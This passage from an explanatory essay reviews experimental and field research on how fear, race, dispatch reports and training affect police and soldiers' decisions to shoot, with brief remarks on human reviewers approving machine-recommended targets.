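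The eye-tracking result is weaker evidence than the result on shooting speed. Twenty officers are too few to rule out a small change in gaze, and suspects who appear suddenly leave little time to look in different places. Fear did affect looking in an earlier pilot study of seven Dutch officers, which Li and Cui also describe. When the cannon threatened them, these officers blinked about three times as often and had their eyes closed for 2.63% of the task, compared with 0.65% without the threat.

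Another experiment suggests that the effect of fear also depends on how a person responds. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012), a suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or an electrified one. Officers shot earlier when the knife was electrified. When they only had to say at what point they would shoot, the electrified knife didn't make them choose an earlier point, although it generally made them more anxious. They also underestimated the suspect's distance similarly with both knives.

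A reviewer who gives a spoken order may therefore be less affected by fear than someone who has to fire in self-defence. But the experiment had no harmless suspects, so it could show whether people shot an approaching attacker earlier but could not test whether fear makes them shoot the wrong person.

### A suicidal man and a bystander with a phone

Real incidents last longer than half a second and require more than one decision. *A Reasonable Officer* (Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues, 2022) put 122 Canadian officers, one at a time, through a staged incident of about nine and a half minutes in an apartment. Each officer carried a pistol that fired laser pulses and wore a belt that delivered an electric shock if the suspect shot them. The researchers let the officers feel the belt's weakest shock and told them that being shot would bring its strongest.

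A radio dispatcher sent the officer to a man who had been drinking heavily and had broken his probation. At the door, a bystander said that the man had committed an assault and demanded that the officer remove him. The man was sitting at a table with a partly hidden knife, which he eventually held to his own throat, threatening to kill himself. Whatever the officer said, the man later threw the knife to the floor, then suddenly pulled out a gun and fired. After the officer shot him, the bystander quickly took out a phone, pointed it at the officer and said that he was recording.

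The officers' heart rates averaged 75 beats per minute at rest and peaked at an average of about 150 between the discovery of the knife and the arrest. Researchers had recorded a similar rate, 146, in officers drawing a gun during real arrests.

Thirty-four officers (28%) made at least one lethal-force error. Fourteen shot the suicidal man while he was holding only the knife, and 25 shot the bystander. These counts include five officers who did both.

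The officers made different mistakes in the two scenarios. Those who shot the suicidal man correctly saw that he had a knife, but treated him as a threat to them when he was threatening himself. Those who shot the bystander mistook a phone for a gun, seconds after someone had fired at them. A system that reliably identified objects might have prevented many of the shots at the bystander. It would have done little for the man with the knife, because correctly labeling him "armed" would not show whom he meant to harm.

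Baldwin and colleagues did not run a calm version of the incident, so the 28% does not measure the effect of fear. They could only compare more aroused officers with less aroused ones, using an index calculated from the heartbeat. The index tracks activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body to fight or flee. Each additional point was associated with 25% higher odds of shooting the suicidal man. An officer who scored one standard deviation (4.7 points) higher than another had almost three times the odds.

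Arousal did not predict who shot the bystander, but fear may still have played a part. Almost everyone was highly aroused by then, so there may have been too little variation to detect a link. Heart rate itself predicted none of the performance scores, so a reviewer's pulse would be a poor warning that their judgment was failing.

Renden, Landman and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers' actions*, found a similar link during arrests. More anxious officers communicated less well and used force less proportionately. As in the Canadian study, this is a correlation, and officers may have become anxious because they were handling the arrest badly.

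### Why more experienced officers made one of the errors more often

Each step up an eight-level training scale was associated with 37% higher odds of shooting the suicidal man, and each additional year of service with 12% higher odds. Baldwin and colleagues had expected training and experience to reduce lethal-force errors. Neither predicted shooting the bystander.

The researchers suggest that people who have practised or seen many similar situations often decide by recognition, matching a new situation to a familiar pattern and taking the first response that seems workable. This is fast and holds up well under stress, but fails when the situation only looks familiar. An officer who had practised many armed confrontations might have recognised "man with a knife" and responded to that, rather than to the crucial fact that the knife was at the man's own throat.

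This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Skills may also fade over a long career. After the researchers controlled for training, officers with more years of service performed slightly worse overall. The researchers suggest that routine requalification may not be enough to maintain skills that officers rarely use. Fading skills could explain the result for service but not the one for training.

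These results may also be due to chance, because only 14 officers shot the suicidal man, which is very few for a statistical model with three predictors. Across all eight levels of training, the estimate implies that the odds of shooting him were about nine times as high for the most trained officers as for the least trained. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from almost no difference to more than 80 times the odds. The link with service is statistically firmer, but it depends on the same 14 officers.

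Officers with more training handled the incident better overall. Average scores rose from 50% among the least trained officers to 74% among members of the tactical team. The scores covered skills such as communication, safety and first aid, so an officer could score well overall and still shoot too early.

Training did not make the Canadian officers less aroused, though those with longer service had somewhat lower heart rates. Specialised Dutch officers, by contrast, seem to have been less frightened to begin with. Li and Cui describe an experiment in which threat raised ordinary officers' anxiety from 3.07 to 4.65 but barely changed that of arrest-team members, which went from 1.88 to 1.99. Their training may have caused this, or calmer officers may be more likely to join arrest teams. The result does not show how arrest-team members would decide when frightened.

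### Infantry, Rangers and SEALs

Katherine Gamble and colleagues (2018) tested active-duty infantry on a realistic course where they had to shoot enemies and spare friends. Under high stress, as Heller recounts, the soldiers shot at more enemies and more friends, which the researchers attributed to a desire for self-preservation. A lower criterion for shooting would produce this pattern.

Whether shooting at friendly targets counts as bad judgment depends partly on what the experiment punishes. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro et al., 2024) mentions an earlier study in which many participants said they had shot at every target because they thought it made them less likely to be "shot". If enemies can hurt you and shooting a friend carries no penalty, shooting at everyone is a sensible way to avoid pain, though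 it would be a terrible policy in a war.

H.R. Lieberman and colleagues (2002) studied Army Rangers and Navy SEALs in simulated combat that included sleep loss, extreme weather, hard physical activity and verbal abuse from superiors. They tested vigilance, reaction time when choosing between responses, logical reasoning and short-term memory, and found substantial declines in all four. They described the declines as larger than those from alcohol intoxication or sedating drugs.

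Heller uses the Ranger and SEAL results to show how combat stress affects judgment, which is reasonable if stress means everything soldiers endure. But the results are poor evidence about fear, because exhaustion alone could have caused much of the decline. In other research Heller cites, performance on a task involving decisions and short-term memory fell by 25% for each day without sleep. For a reviewer, the results may be more relevant to shift length than to danger. They also can't be turned into a false-alarm rate, because the Rangers and SEALs were not choosing between armed and unarmed people.

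### A threat of shock that changed little

Cantelon and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of threat in 79 male US soldiers. Each soldier first learned two camouflage patterns, one worn by friends and the other by enemies. Computer-generated figures then walked towards him in a virtual-reality room, and he had to shoot the enemies and let the friends pass. Every error brought an electric shock to the torso on one day and only a vibration on another.

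The threat of shock had no significant effect on sensitivity or criterion. Average d′ was slightly higher with shocks than with vibrations (1.4 against 1.1), so there was no sign that threat made the soldiers worse at telling friends from enemies. With shocks, they shot enemies from farther away and were less confident in their decisions, with an average rating of 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.8.

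The shocks seem to have frightened hardly anyone. On a scale from 20 to 80, average anxiety was 33 after the session with shocks and 32 after the one with vibrations, both within the range for little or no anxiety. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not differ between the sessions. Heart rate during the shooting task was about 90 beats per minute with shocks and 83 with vibrations, far below the Canadian officers' 150. Each soldier had chosen the highest shock they would tolerate, and the researchers used the level below it where they could.

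The experiment is therefore weak evidence that soldiers can decide well when afraid. It mostly shows that a mild and fairly predictable shock does not frighten them. With only 15 shooting trials per session, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in errors.

Ambiguous uniforms, which the researchers made by blending the two patterns, had a much clearer effect. False alarms rose from 12% for clear patterns to 27% for blended ones in the sessions with shocks, and from 11% to 29% in the sessions with vibrations. The soldiers were more willing to shoot when they were less sure whom they were looking at, whether or not a mistake would hurt.

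The punishments may explain part of the difference from the earlier experiments. Cantelon and colleagues gave a shock for shooting a friend as well as for missing an enemy, so shooting at everyone would not have protected the soldiers. In the Dutch experiment, pellets came only in trials with armed suspects. But in an experiment on freezing, people became readier to shoot even though both errors were punished.

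### When arousal helps

In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* (2019), 22 civilians and 54 police recruits faced opponents who drew either a gun or a phone. Which of the two opponents they faced signalled whether a wrong or late response would bring a shock. According to EPAN Lab's *New paper published in Nature Scientific Reports*, people were more "trigger prone" under threat, but freezing beforehand seemed to help their decisions.

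Freezing here means a brief stillness in which the heart slows while a person waits for danger, not an inability to act. It may give them time to take in the scene. The harmful part of fear may therefore be switching to action too soon, which would fit the Dutch officers' fast, mistaken shots.

Modupe Akinola and Wendy Berry Mendes (2012) found another possible benefit. They put 81 police officers through a stressful social task and then had them play a version of the shooter game. Officers whose cortisol rose more had fewer misses with armed Black men relative to armed White men. That would be better judgment if the officers were more alert to guns, but they may simply have been readier to shoot Black men. The stress also didn't come from physical danger.

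Baldwin and colleagues distinguish arousal that meets the demands of a situation from arousal that is too high or too low for it. The distinction is probably right, but it is not useful yet because no one can say in advance where the boundary lies. A researcher can label arousal "adaptive" after a good decision and "maladaptive" after a bad one, so the theory can fit any result.

Other evidence suggests that the level of arousal matters less than what people do while aroused. Li and Cui describe an exercise in which 44 US officers faced an armed attacker and their heart rates rose from about 86 to 181 beats per minute. One group made fewer, larger eye movements and kept looking at possible threats. Those officers returned fire 85.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest, although both groups' heart rates rose by similar amounts. However, the exercise did not measure whether officers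 spared harmless people.

### How much pellets and shocks can show about fear of death

Few people have taken part in this research. Li and Cui searched four databases for eye-tracking studies of police decisions to use force and found 15 that met their criteria, all from Europe or North America. The eight that examined stress had 311 participants in total, about half of them in four studies by overlapping teams of Dutch researchers. The review excludes work without eye-tracking results, such as the Canadian apartment study, but the military experiments are not much larger. A more recent one, *Psychological, physical, and cognitive factors that influence tactical performance*, had only 25 soldiers, who performed virtual-reality tasks like those of Cantelon and colleagues.

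Li and Cui describe an increase in mistaken shootings under stress as a consistent finding, but the direct evidence in the studies they review comes mainly from the two Dutch cannon experiments. In a third experiment, with 49 police trainees, stress led some trainees to make more errors and others to make fewer, depending on their beliefs about race. The Dutch result is credible because the researchers obtained it twice, but no independent group has repeated it in the work the review covers.

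The bodily reactions in the stronger experiments resemble those in real encounters. Heart rates were similar, and 88% of the Canadian officers reported at least a little tunnel vision and 91% some sense of acting on automatic pilot. Baldwin and colleagues cite a survey of 157 officers who had been in real shootings, in which the figures were 79% and 74%. But similar heart rates do not prove similar fear, since physical effort and excitement also raise heart rate. The Canadian officers' reports of such distortions did not predict how well they performed.

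A person who expects a pellet in the leg knows they will survive. Fear of death might raise false alarms much more, or it might cause a different reaction, such as paralysis or flight. A harmless shock that frightened nobody had no clear effect on errors, while painful pellets that did frighten people had a moderate effect. These results are a weak basis for predicting errors in a firefight, because the two experiments used different tasks and different people, and researchers cannot expose participants to a real threat of death.

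The experiments could also exaggerate the problem. An officer who shoots a man on a screen kills no one and won't face an inquiry, so the usual reasons for holding fire are mostly missing while the threat of pain remains. Armed suspects also appear far more often in these tests than on an ordinary patrol, which leads people to expect a gun. For both reasons, the rise in false alarms from the calm to the frightened condition is more informative than either rate alone. An 18% false-alarm rate in these tests does not mean that frightened police officers shoot 18% of the people who surrender to them.

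The results also apply much more directly to a soldier approving a gun turret's fire while under attack than to a distant drone operator, who may instead fear for the troops they are protecting or fear being blamed for a mistake. The experiments threatened participants only with pellets or shocks, so they did not test either of those fears.

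## Race and prior information in realistic simulators and shooting records

Players of Correll's video game saw a still picture of a man they knew nothing about, and students in particular were more willing to shoot him if he was Black. A police officer usually knows more, because a dispatcher has described the call and the officer has seen the person talk or move for some time before having to decide. This information could make race matter less by giving the officer better evidence, or it could be wrong and cause new mistakes. Researchers have studied both possibilities in simulators that show officers life-size films, and have looked for racial differences in police records of real incidents.

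### Spokane officers were slower to shoot Black suspects

James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, tested 80 patrol officers in Spokane, Washington, about half of the city's patrol division. Seventy-six were White, and the officers averaged 14.5 years of experience. Each officer stood in uniform three metres from a screen, carrying a real pistol modified to fire infrared light. After a short briefing about the call, the officer spoke to the people in the film and tried to take control of the situation. The suspect eventually either pulled out a gun and fired at the officer or pulled out something harmless, such as a phone. Officers held fire by doing nothing, as they would on the street, instead of pressing a button.

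The results were the opposite of the usual video game results. Officers shot 54 of 387 unarmed White suspects (14%) but only 2 of 274 unarmed Black suspects (0.7%). They also took longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White suspects, averaging 1.32 seconds compared with 1.09. The slower correct shots and fewer false alarms suggest that these officers had a higher criterion for shooting Black suspects.

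James and colleagues say the officers were slightly more than three times less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects. Their own counts imply a factor of about 19, or an odds ratio of about 22. They may have reported the logarithm of the odds ratio by mistake, since the natural logarithm of 22 is 3.1 and their type of regression gives results as logarithms.

Such a large difference calls for caution. Each officer faced at most seven unarmed White suspects and five unarmed Black ones, so one or two confusing films with White actors could have produced many of the 54 errors. The researchers matched the films for the suspect's demeanour, language, distance and movement, but the actors, their exact clothes and the lengths of the films differed. They checked whether errors clustered among particular officers but do not report the same check for films. They also ran short of films with Black suspects,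 so officers saw twice as many White suspects as Black ones in the second half of the experiment.

Officers might also have guessed that the experiment was about race and taken extra care. James and colleagues think this unlikely. They told neither the officers nor the laboratory staff that they would compare suspects by race, and they gave the only obviously racial test during an hour of other mental tests in a five-and-a-half-hour day. Their only direct evidence is anecdotal, from officers who said they had no idea the experiment was about race. They also argue that a delay of a fifth of a second is too short for a deliberate attempt to look unbiased. But an officer who had decided beforehand to be careful with Black suspects would not need to deliberate again each time.

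The researchers favor the explanation that officers worry about the social and legal consequences of shooting a Black person, and that this worry has become a habit. They cite interviews by the criminologist David Klinger, including one with an officer who was thinking about the next day's news while ordering a Black man to drop his rifle. If they are right, fear of blame can raise an officer's criterion for shooting, whereas fear of injury seemed to lower it in the Dutch cannon experiments. The simulator work did not test this explanation, because it did not vary how much blame an officer could expect.

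The officers took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair Black or White faces with weapons. Ninety-six per cent of them associated Black faces with weapons at least slightly, but their scores did not predict whom they shot. They mistakenly shot only two Black suspects, which is too few to reveal much of a pattern, so the result is weak evidence that such associations are harmless.

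### Milwaukee officers made more errors with calm Black suspects

*Modeling Police Officers’ Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator* (Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which found a racial difference in the other direction. The researchers showed 659 Milwaukee officers films of eight kinds of incident, including traffic stops, a shoplifting and a suspected break-in, and gave them dispatch information before each one. The suspects were either antagonistic, for example cursing at the officer, or non-antagonistic.

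Officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed White suspects, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic. Replication Index's *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025) puts the ratio at about 1.5, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 2. When officers fired at unarmed, non-antagonistic suspects, they fired an average of 2.4 shots at Black suspects and 1.6 at White suspects.

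The difference seems to have arisen late in the encounter. Officers took hold of their guns equally often and equally early for Black and White suspects, about 14 seconds into the film. In the drift diffusion model, the type of incident and the suspect's behaviour changed how close to the "shoot" threshold officers started. Race instead affected the evidence they gathered once the object was visible, as it had for the students in the earlier video-game research.

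These two influences had the largest effects on the officers' decisions, larger than that of race. Perhaps antagonism was such a strong cue that race added little, whereas race had more influence when the suspect was calm.

The researchers had not predicted this result, and it depends on only a few actors. In each kind of incident, one Black actor and one White actor played the non-antagonistic suspect, so a difference in how the two men reached into a pocket could look like an effect of race. Pleskac and colleagues think differences in behaviour may explain part of the result. They simulated 100 repetitions of the experiment and found the same pattern in 81, but the simulations assumed their original estimate was about right.

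The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack also criticizes the delay in publishing in his Replication Index review, which he wrote with ChatGPT. He notes that the researchers collected the data in 2017. In 2019, two of them published papers that reported no general anti-Black disparity in police shootings and did not mention the simulator results. They later retracted one of the papers. Schimmack is right that readers should have known about the experiment, but it does not directly contradict an analysis of fatal shootings. The racial difference in the simulator concerned unarmed people, while most fatal shootings involve armed people.

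The Spokane and Milwaukee results are hard to reconcile. The experiments differed in department, films, year and number of officers. The Milwaukee experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and its analysis accounted for differences between films and actors. Even so, neither experiment supports a single figure for how much race affects an officer's decision.

### Cesario's case against the laboratory tasks

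Cesario, who helped run the Milwaukee experiment, argues that psychologists should stop using simple laboratory tasks to explain racial disparities in police shootings. He does not dispute that students show bias in the video game, but he gives three reasons against applying that finding to real police shootings.

The game leaves out information that officers may have, such as a dispatcher's report, knowledge of the neighbourhood, past dealings with the person, or how the person responded to instructions. A student playing the game has little except race to go on, so race may have an effect that it would not have if the student had better evidence.

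The game also gives guns to Black and White men equally often. Cesario argues that police mostly shoot people during suspected violent crimes, and that rates of violent crime differ between racial groups. Black people could then be over-represented among the people police shoot even if every officer applied the same criterion to everyone.

Bias in the game depends on conditions that Cesario considers rare in real shootings. Players see the man's race and the object together and must answer almost at once, but officers usually know a person's race long before they decide whether to shoot.

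Cesario also reports that he and a colleague reviewed the simulator studies and counted the results of every test for racial bias. About 5% showed bias against Black suspects and almost 40% showed bias against White suspects. A count like this gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one. Still, if almost 40% of tests show greater caution with Black suspects, race is affecting officers' decisions.

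In *Missing context from experimental studies amplifies, rather than negates, racial bias* (2022), Jasperse, Stillerman and Amodio agree with him that the tasks omit the context of real decisions and so have limited relevance to racial disparities, but they reject his conclusion. They argue that the missing context contains institutional and individual biases, which are more likely to enlarge the disparities than to remove them. For example, if callers more often mistake a Black man's phone for a gun, dispatch information will carry their bias to an officer who may have none.

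An experiment that makes race uninformative is useful despite the objection that crime rates differ between racial groups, because it can test whether people can disregard race when they should. A group's average crime rate is weak evidence of what one man has in his hand, and there are moral reasons to ignore it even when it carries some information.

In his *Reply to the commentaries*, Cesario says that most defenders of experimental psychology did not answer his main arguments. He argues convincingly that a percentage from the video game cannot be used as an estimate for the street. His argument is weaker if he takes the game's omission of context to show that real officers are less biased, because that depends on whether the information officers receive is accurate and fair. He also concedes that bias may enter earlier, such as when officers decide whom to stop.

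### How a false report produces a mistaken shooting

*How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) provides the main experimental support for Cesario's point about missing information. Johnson and his colleagues added a message to the video game that players read for two seconds before the scenes began. The message always gave the man's race correctly. On half the trials it also said he was armed, which was true 75% of the time. When it did not mention a weapon, 25% of the men were armed. Players had 650 milliseconds to respond to each man.

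The table gives the error rates from the last of their three experiments, for 118 students and the officers who received messages. The researchers randomly assigned 100 officers to either the game with messages or the ordinary version.

| Players | Message | Unarmed men shot | Armed men not shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | Race only | 13.3% | 25.0% |
| Officers | Race and "armed" | 21.7% | 14.5% |
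| Students | Race only | 18.5% | 32.9% |
| Students | Race and "armed" | 29.2% | 18.9% |

A false report that a man was armed raised officers' false alarms by more than half. Calculated from the officers' averages, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.8 with either message, but the criterion falls from about 0.22 to −0.14 with the "armed" message. The word "armed" therefore made officers readier to shoot without making them worse at telling guns from phones.

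This was sensible, because the messages were usually right. If all errors counted equally, the best policy for an officer with a d′ of 1.8 would be to move the criterion much further, from about 0.6 to −0.6. The officers made errors on about 16% of trials, while a player with the same d′ who ignored the messages would have made errors on at least about 18%. The messages reduced total errors but made errors more likely when they wrongly described an unarmed man as armed, which an organisation that measured only overall accuracy would miss.

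In the diffusion model, the message mainly affected the evidence players gathered after the man appeared. When they had been told "armed", a gun pushed them more strongly towards shooting and a harmless object pushed them less strongly away from it. Johnson and colleagues had also expected "armed" to move players closer to the "shoot" threshold before the man appeared, but players started slightly further from it. If the model is right, telling people to keep an open mind until they see the object may not be enough, because the message also changes how they interpret the object.

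The researchers tested whether the model could detect a change in starting point. They had 102 other students play under two scoring schemes, one that rewarded shooting and one that rewarded holding fire, in varying order. The starting point moved in the expected direction, which makes the odd result harder to dismiss as a fault in the model. But the scoring also changed the evidence players gathered, so the two parts of the decision may not be as separate as the model implies.

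Cesario relies on a different result from the same paper. Without any message, students shot about 23% of unarmed Black men and 18% of unarmed White men. When a message told them the man's race in advance, the racial difference in errors disappeared, whether or not the message also mentioned a weapon. Knowing someone's race two seconds earlier may give people time to control a stereotype.

The evidence for officers is weaker. They showed no significant racial difference in errors with or without a message, so their decisions had no clear bias for the messages to remove. In the model, officers without a message started closer to "shoot" for Black men, but they also required more evidence before making either choice, which apparently kept the effect small. The messages were equally accurate for both races, so the experiment could not test whether biased reports lead to biased decisions.

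Reports of weapons are common before real shootings. Johnson and colleagues estimated from a *Guardian* database that US officers had dispatch information in 64% of recorded shootings, and information about whether the person was armed in 55%. The head of one emergency dispatch centre told them that callers sometimes invent a weapon to get a faster response.

In November 2014 a dispatcher told Cleveland police that a Black male on a swing was pointing a gun at people. Within seconds of arriving, an officer shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with an airsoft pistol. The caller had said that the gun was probably fake and its owner probably a juvenile, but the dispatcher did not pass this on. Leaving out such details can mislead an officer even when most of the message is accurate.

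In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), the criminologist Paul Taylor tested the effect of false reports in a simulator. He randomly assigned 306 working officers to hear different versions of a call about a man who might be armed. When the man pulled out a phone, about six in ten of the officers who had heard that he had a gun shot him, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who had heard that he had a phone and a little over a quarter of those who had heard nothing about what he was holding.

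The effect is much larger than in the video game. One reason may be that Taylor's officers had no warning that reports could be wrong, whereas Johnson and colleagues told players that the weapon information would not always be correct. The man's movement was also ambiguous, which gave officers' expectations more influence. The result comes from a single staged incident, so the effect could be much larger or smaller on another call.

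A mistaken report can lead an officer to kill someone even if the officer is neither afraid nor prejudiced. If the report makes the officer 75% sure that a person is armed, the officer should conclude that the person is probably unarmed only after seeing something more than three times as likely with a harmless object as with a weapon. A half-second glimpse may not provide evidence that strong. The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer who has first seen a machine's wrong recommendation.

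### The same shootings compared with different totals

Unlike simulators, shooting records can in principle show whether police treat people differently by race in real encounters, but the answer depends heavily on what researchers compare the shootings with. Suppose police in a city shoot 20 White people and 12 Black people over several years.

| Shootings divided by | White total | Black total | White rate | Black rate | Black rate ÷ White rate |
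|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 500,000 | 100,000 | 4 per 100,000 | 12 per 100,000 | 3.0 |
| Police stops | 20,000 | 12,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Arrests for violent crime | 1,000 | 800 | 20 per 1,000 | 15 per 1,000 | 0.75 |

The same 32 shootings can suggest severe bias against Black people, no bias, or bias against White people, depending on the benchmark used. Population is the right benchmark for measuring the burden of police shootings on each group, but using it doesn't separate an officer's decision to shoot from everything that led to the encounter. Stops and arrests are closer to that decision, but police also decide whom to stop and arrest. Arrests for violent crime are also a poor guide to the risk of a mistaken shooting during a traffic stop.

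Cesario favours comparing fatal shootings with rates of violent crime, and cites research in which this comparison accounts for much or all of the racial difference in those shootings. The comparison suits shootings of armed attackers better than shootings of people who posed no threat, because the latter do not necessarily follow the rate of violent crime.

### How biased stops can hide biased force

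Dividing shootings by stops can conceal bias if officers stop people of one race on weaker grounds, even though it seems like a natural way to isolate what officers do once they meet someone.

Suppose that officers stop 1,000 White people, all on serious suspicion, and use force against 100 of them. They also stop 1,000 Black people on equally serious suspicion and use force against 150. This is a clear bias, since the situations are alike. Now suppose they stop another 1,000 Black people for trivial reasons that they would have overlooked in a White person, and use force against 40 of them.

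Officers were 50% more likely to use force against a Black person than against a White person in a comparable stop, and they used force against 40 other Black people whom they would not have stopped if those people had been White. Yet the records show force in 10% of stops of White people and 9.5% (190 of 2,000) of stops of Black people, so officers appear to treat Black people slightly more gently. Controlling for the reason for the stop might correct the comparison, but only if the records describe that reason accurately.

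An audit of human oversight could go wrong in the same way. If a machine selects many weakly supported targets from one group, a reviewer will reject many of them, and the group's approval rate may look reassuringly low. The reviewer could still require less evidence to approve attacks on that group than on others.

The dispute over the economist Roland Fryer's work centres on this problem. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force*, which first appeared in 2016, reported that Black and Hispanic people were more than 50% more likely than White people to experience lesser force, such as pushing or handcuffing, in encounters with police. Allowing for context and the civilian's behaviour reduced the difference but did not remove it. Fryer found no racial difference in shootings, using detailed records from Houston.

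In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo replied that police records contain only the people officers chose to stop, so any racial bias in that choice distorts later comparisons. They reanalysed Fryer's New York data on lesser force and concluded that the usual method could severely underestimate bias or hide it entirely.

Their argument weakens the case for "no difference" more than it establishes the true difference. The size of the correction depends on how many stops were discriminatory, which cannot be determined from the records. Its direction depends on whether the extra stops were less likely to end in force, as in the example above. Their reanalysis also concerned lesser force, so it does not show that Houston officers were biased in their decisions to shoot. A similar problem could, however, affect Fryer's comparison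 of shootings with arrests.

### Who survives a police shooting

In *Are Police Racially Biased in the Decision to Shoot?*, Clark, Cohen and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the problem by studying only people whom police had shot. Their reasoning resembles a test for bias in mortgage lending. If a bank demands stronger applications from Black borrowers, those who get loans should repay more reliably. Similarly, if officers shoot Black people in less dangerous situations, a smaller share of those shootings should be fatal. The inference is valid only if people who are threatening an officer are more likely to die when shot.

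The researchers asked the 50 largest local jurisdictions in the United States for records, but only eight supplied usable data for comparing Black and White people. Between 2010 and 2017, 52% of cases involving White people were fatal, compared with 33% of those involving Black people and 58% of those involving Hispanic people. The difference between Black and White people remained after adjusting for city and distance to a trauma centre.

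They then estimated how many of the Black people would not have been shot if they had been White. Let W be the fatality rate for White people and B the rate for Black people. Suppose that Black people whom police would have shot anyway die at least as often as White people do. To get the smallest possible estimate, suppose also that none of the additional shootings is fatal. If p is the share of additional shootings, B is then at least (1 − p)W, and so:

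p ≥ 1 − B/W

The raw rates give a minimum of about 36%. After adjusting for the city and the distance to a trauma centre, Clark and colleagues put the minimum at 30%, which they translate into 156 of 497 Black civilians. Those figures seem to count officer-civilian pairs rather than individuals, because the full set contains 1,274 pairs from only 748 incidents, so the percentage is safer to quote than the number of people.

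This evidence about lethal force points to a lower criterion for shooting Black people. But survival is an indirect measure of danger, because it also depends on the victim's age, the distance of the shot and the number of bullets, which the analysis omits. Clark and colleagues calculate that an omitted factor would need to be at least three times as strong as any they measured to remove the result. This offers limited reassurance, because they measured only location, year and distance to a trauma centre. The high fatality rate among Hispanic people makes some alternative explanations less likely, such as generally better medical care for minority victims.

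Clark and colleagues also suggest how Fryer's results could be consistent with bias. If Black people expect officers to be quick to use force, they may be more careful not to escalate an encounter. They would then experience more non-lethal force without necessarily experiencing more lethal force. This is plausible, but testing it would require data on how civilians behave in all encounters with police, which the departments could not provide.

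### Officers sent to similar emergency calls

Emergency calls offer another way around the benchmark problem, because officers do not choose whom they meet. Mark Hoekstra and CarlyWill Sloan used more than two million calls from two US cities in *Does Race Matter for Police Use of Force? Evidence from 911 Calls*. Dispatchers generally send whoever is available, which makes the assignment almost random, so White and Black officers working in the same area at the same time go to similar calls.

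White officers increased their use of force, both overall and with guns, much more than minority officers did when the calls came from neighbourhoods with more minority residents. White and Black officers used guns about equally often in White and mixed neighbourhoods, but White officers were about five times as likely as Black officers to use them in mostly Black neighbourhoods.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of stops, because differences in the calls are unlikely to explain the result. But it measures only how White and Black officers differ, so it will not reveal a bias they share. The gun result also rests on far fewer events than the result for all force, because officers rarely use guns. The comparison also does not separate the civilian's race from other features of the neighbourhood that White and Black officers might respond to differently.

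### Records rarely measure fear or available time

None of these field studies measured how frightened officers were or how long they had to decide. Police records mostly contain the outcome, the place and a few facts about the people involved. Clark and colleagues could not obtain objective data on what civilians did before officers shot them, and did not have the officers' race. A racial difference in such records could come from fear, haste, a false report or a deliberate choice.

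Officers' own accounts may be honest, but they cannot serve as an independent measure of fear. US law judges an officer's use of force by whether it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an officer who has shot someone has a strong reason to say that the threat was serious and that there was little time to respond.

An analysis of shootings by Philadelphia police comes closer to measuring the kind of false alarms seen in the laboratory. According to James and colleagues, George Fachner and Steven Carter (2015) looked for cases in which officers mistook an object or movement for a threat, such as a phone for a gun. These mistakes accounted for a larger share of the shootings of unarmed Black people than of the shootings of other unarmed people. The analysis cannot provide a false-alarm rate, because it could not show how often officers saw a phone and correctly held fire.

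Body-worn cameras could supply some of the missing information. James and colleagues propose scoring the footage for the difficulty of each encounter as well as the officer's performance. Researchers could also measure the time between an object becoming visible and the first shot. Calculating how often officers make mistakes would also require footage of encounters in which nobody fired.

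## Training, and tactics that give officers more time

Frightened officers shoot more people who are surrendering, and a false report can lead even a calm officer to shoot someone holding a phone. Police forces and armies mostly respond to such errors with training. Some courses try to make a frightened person perform more like a calm one, and others teach officers to think of several explanations for what they see. Another approach is to change tactics so that fewer encounters require a half-second decision.

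Researchers have tested all of these, but often by measuring marksmanship, eye movements or heart rate instead of wrongful shootings.

### Practising while someone shoots back

The most direct way to prepare for fear is to practise while afraid. In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) tested 27 police officers in a shooting exercise against an opponent. In the frightening version, the opponent fired back with coloured soap cartridges. One group trained under fire and the other without it. Before training, being shot at made both groups less accurate. Afterwards, it no longer affected the accuracy of the group that had trained under fire, while the other group still shot as badly under fire as before. The benefit was still there four months later.

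That exercise measured how well officers hit an opponent, so it could not show whether they would hold fire when the opponent was harmless. The same research group tested this in 2015 with the "shootback cannon". According to Li and Cui, the researchers randomly divided 57 officers into four groups. Sixteen practised on high-threat video scenarios, 18 on low-threat video scenarios and 13 in high-threat real-life scenarios, while 10 served as controls.

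After three weeks of practice, the threat of pellets still made officers shoot more surrendering suspects. None of the trained groups reduced these errors significantly more than the controls did. Each group was small, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

Aiming and deciding therefore seem to be separate skills, and improving only officers' aim makes their mistaken shots more likely to hit. In the original cannon experiment, frightened officers shot at about 18% of surrendering suspects, and 78% of their shots were on target. Suppose training had restored the 84% accuracy they had when calm, without changing their decisions. If each mistake involved one shot, officers would have hit about 15 of every 100 surrendering suspects instead of 14.

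### Breathing and heart-rate training

Judith Andersen, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues developed a four-day course to help officers control their bodies' reaction to fear. Officers learn to breathe slowly while watching a display of their heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which slow breathing tends to increase. They then use the technique in increasingly stressful scenarios.

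*Reducing Lethal Force Errors by Modulating Police Physiology* (2018) reports that 57 front-line officers made significantly fewer lethal-force errors after training with this kind of feedback, and that the improvement lasted 12 months. But the experiment compared the officers with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tests.

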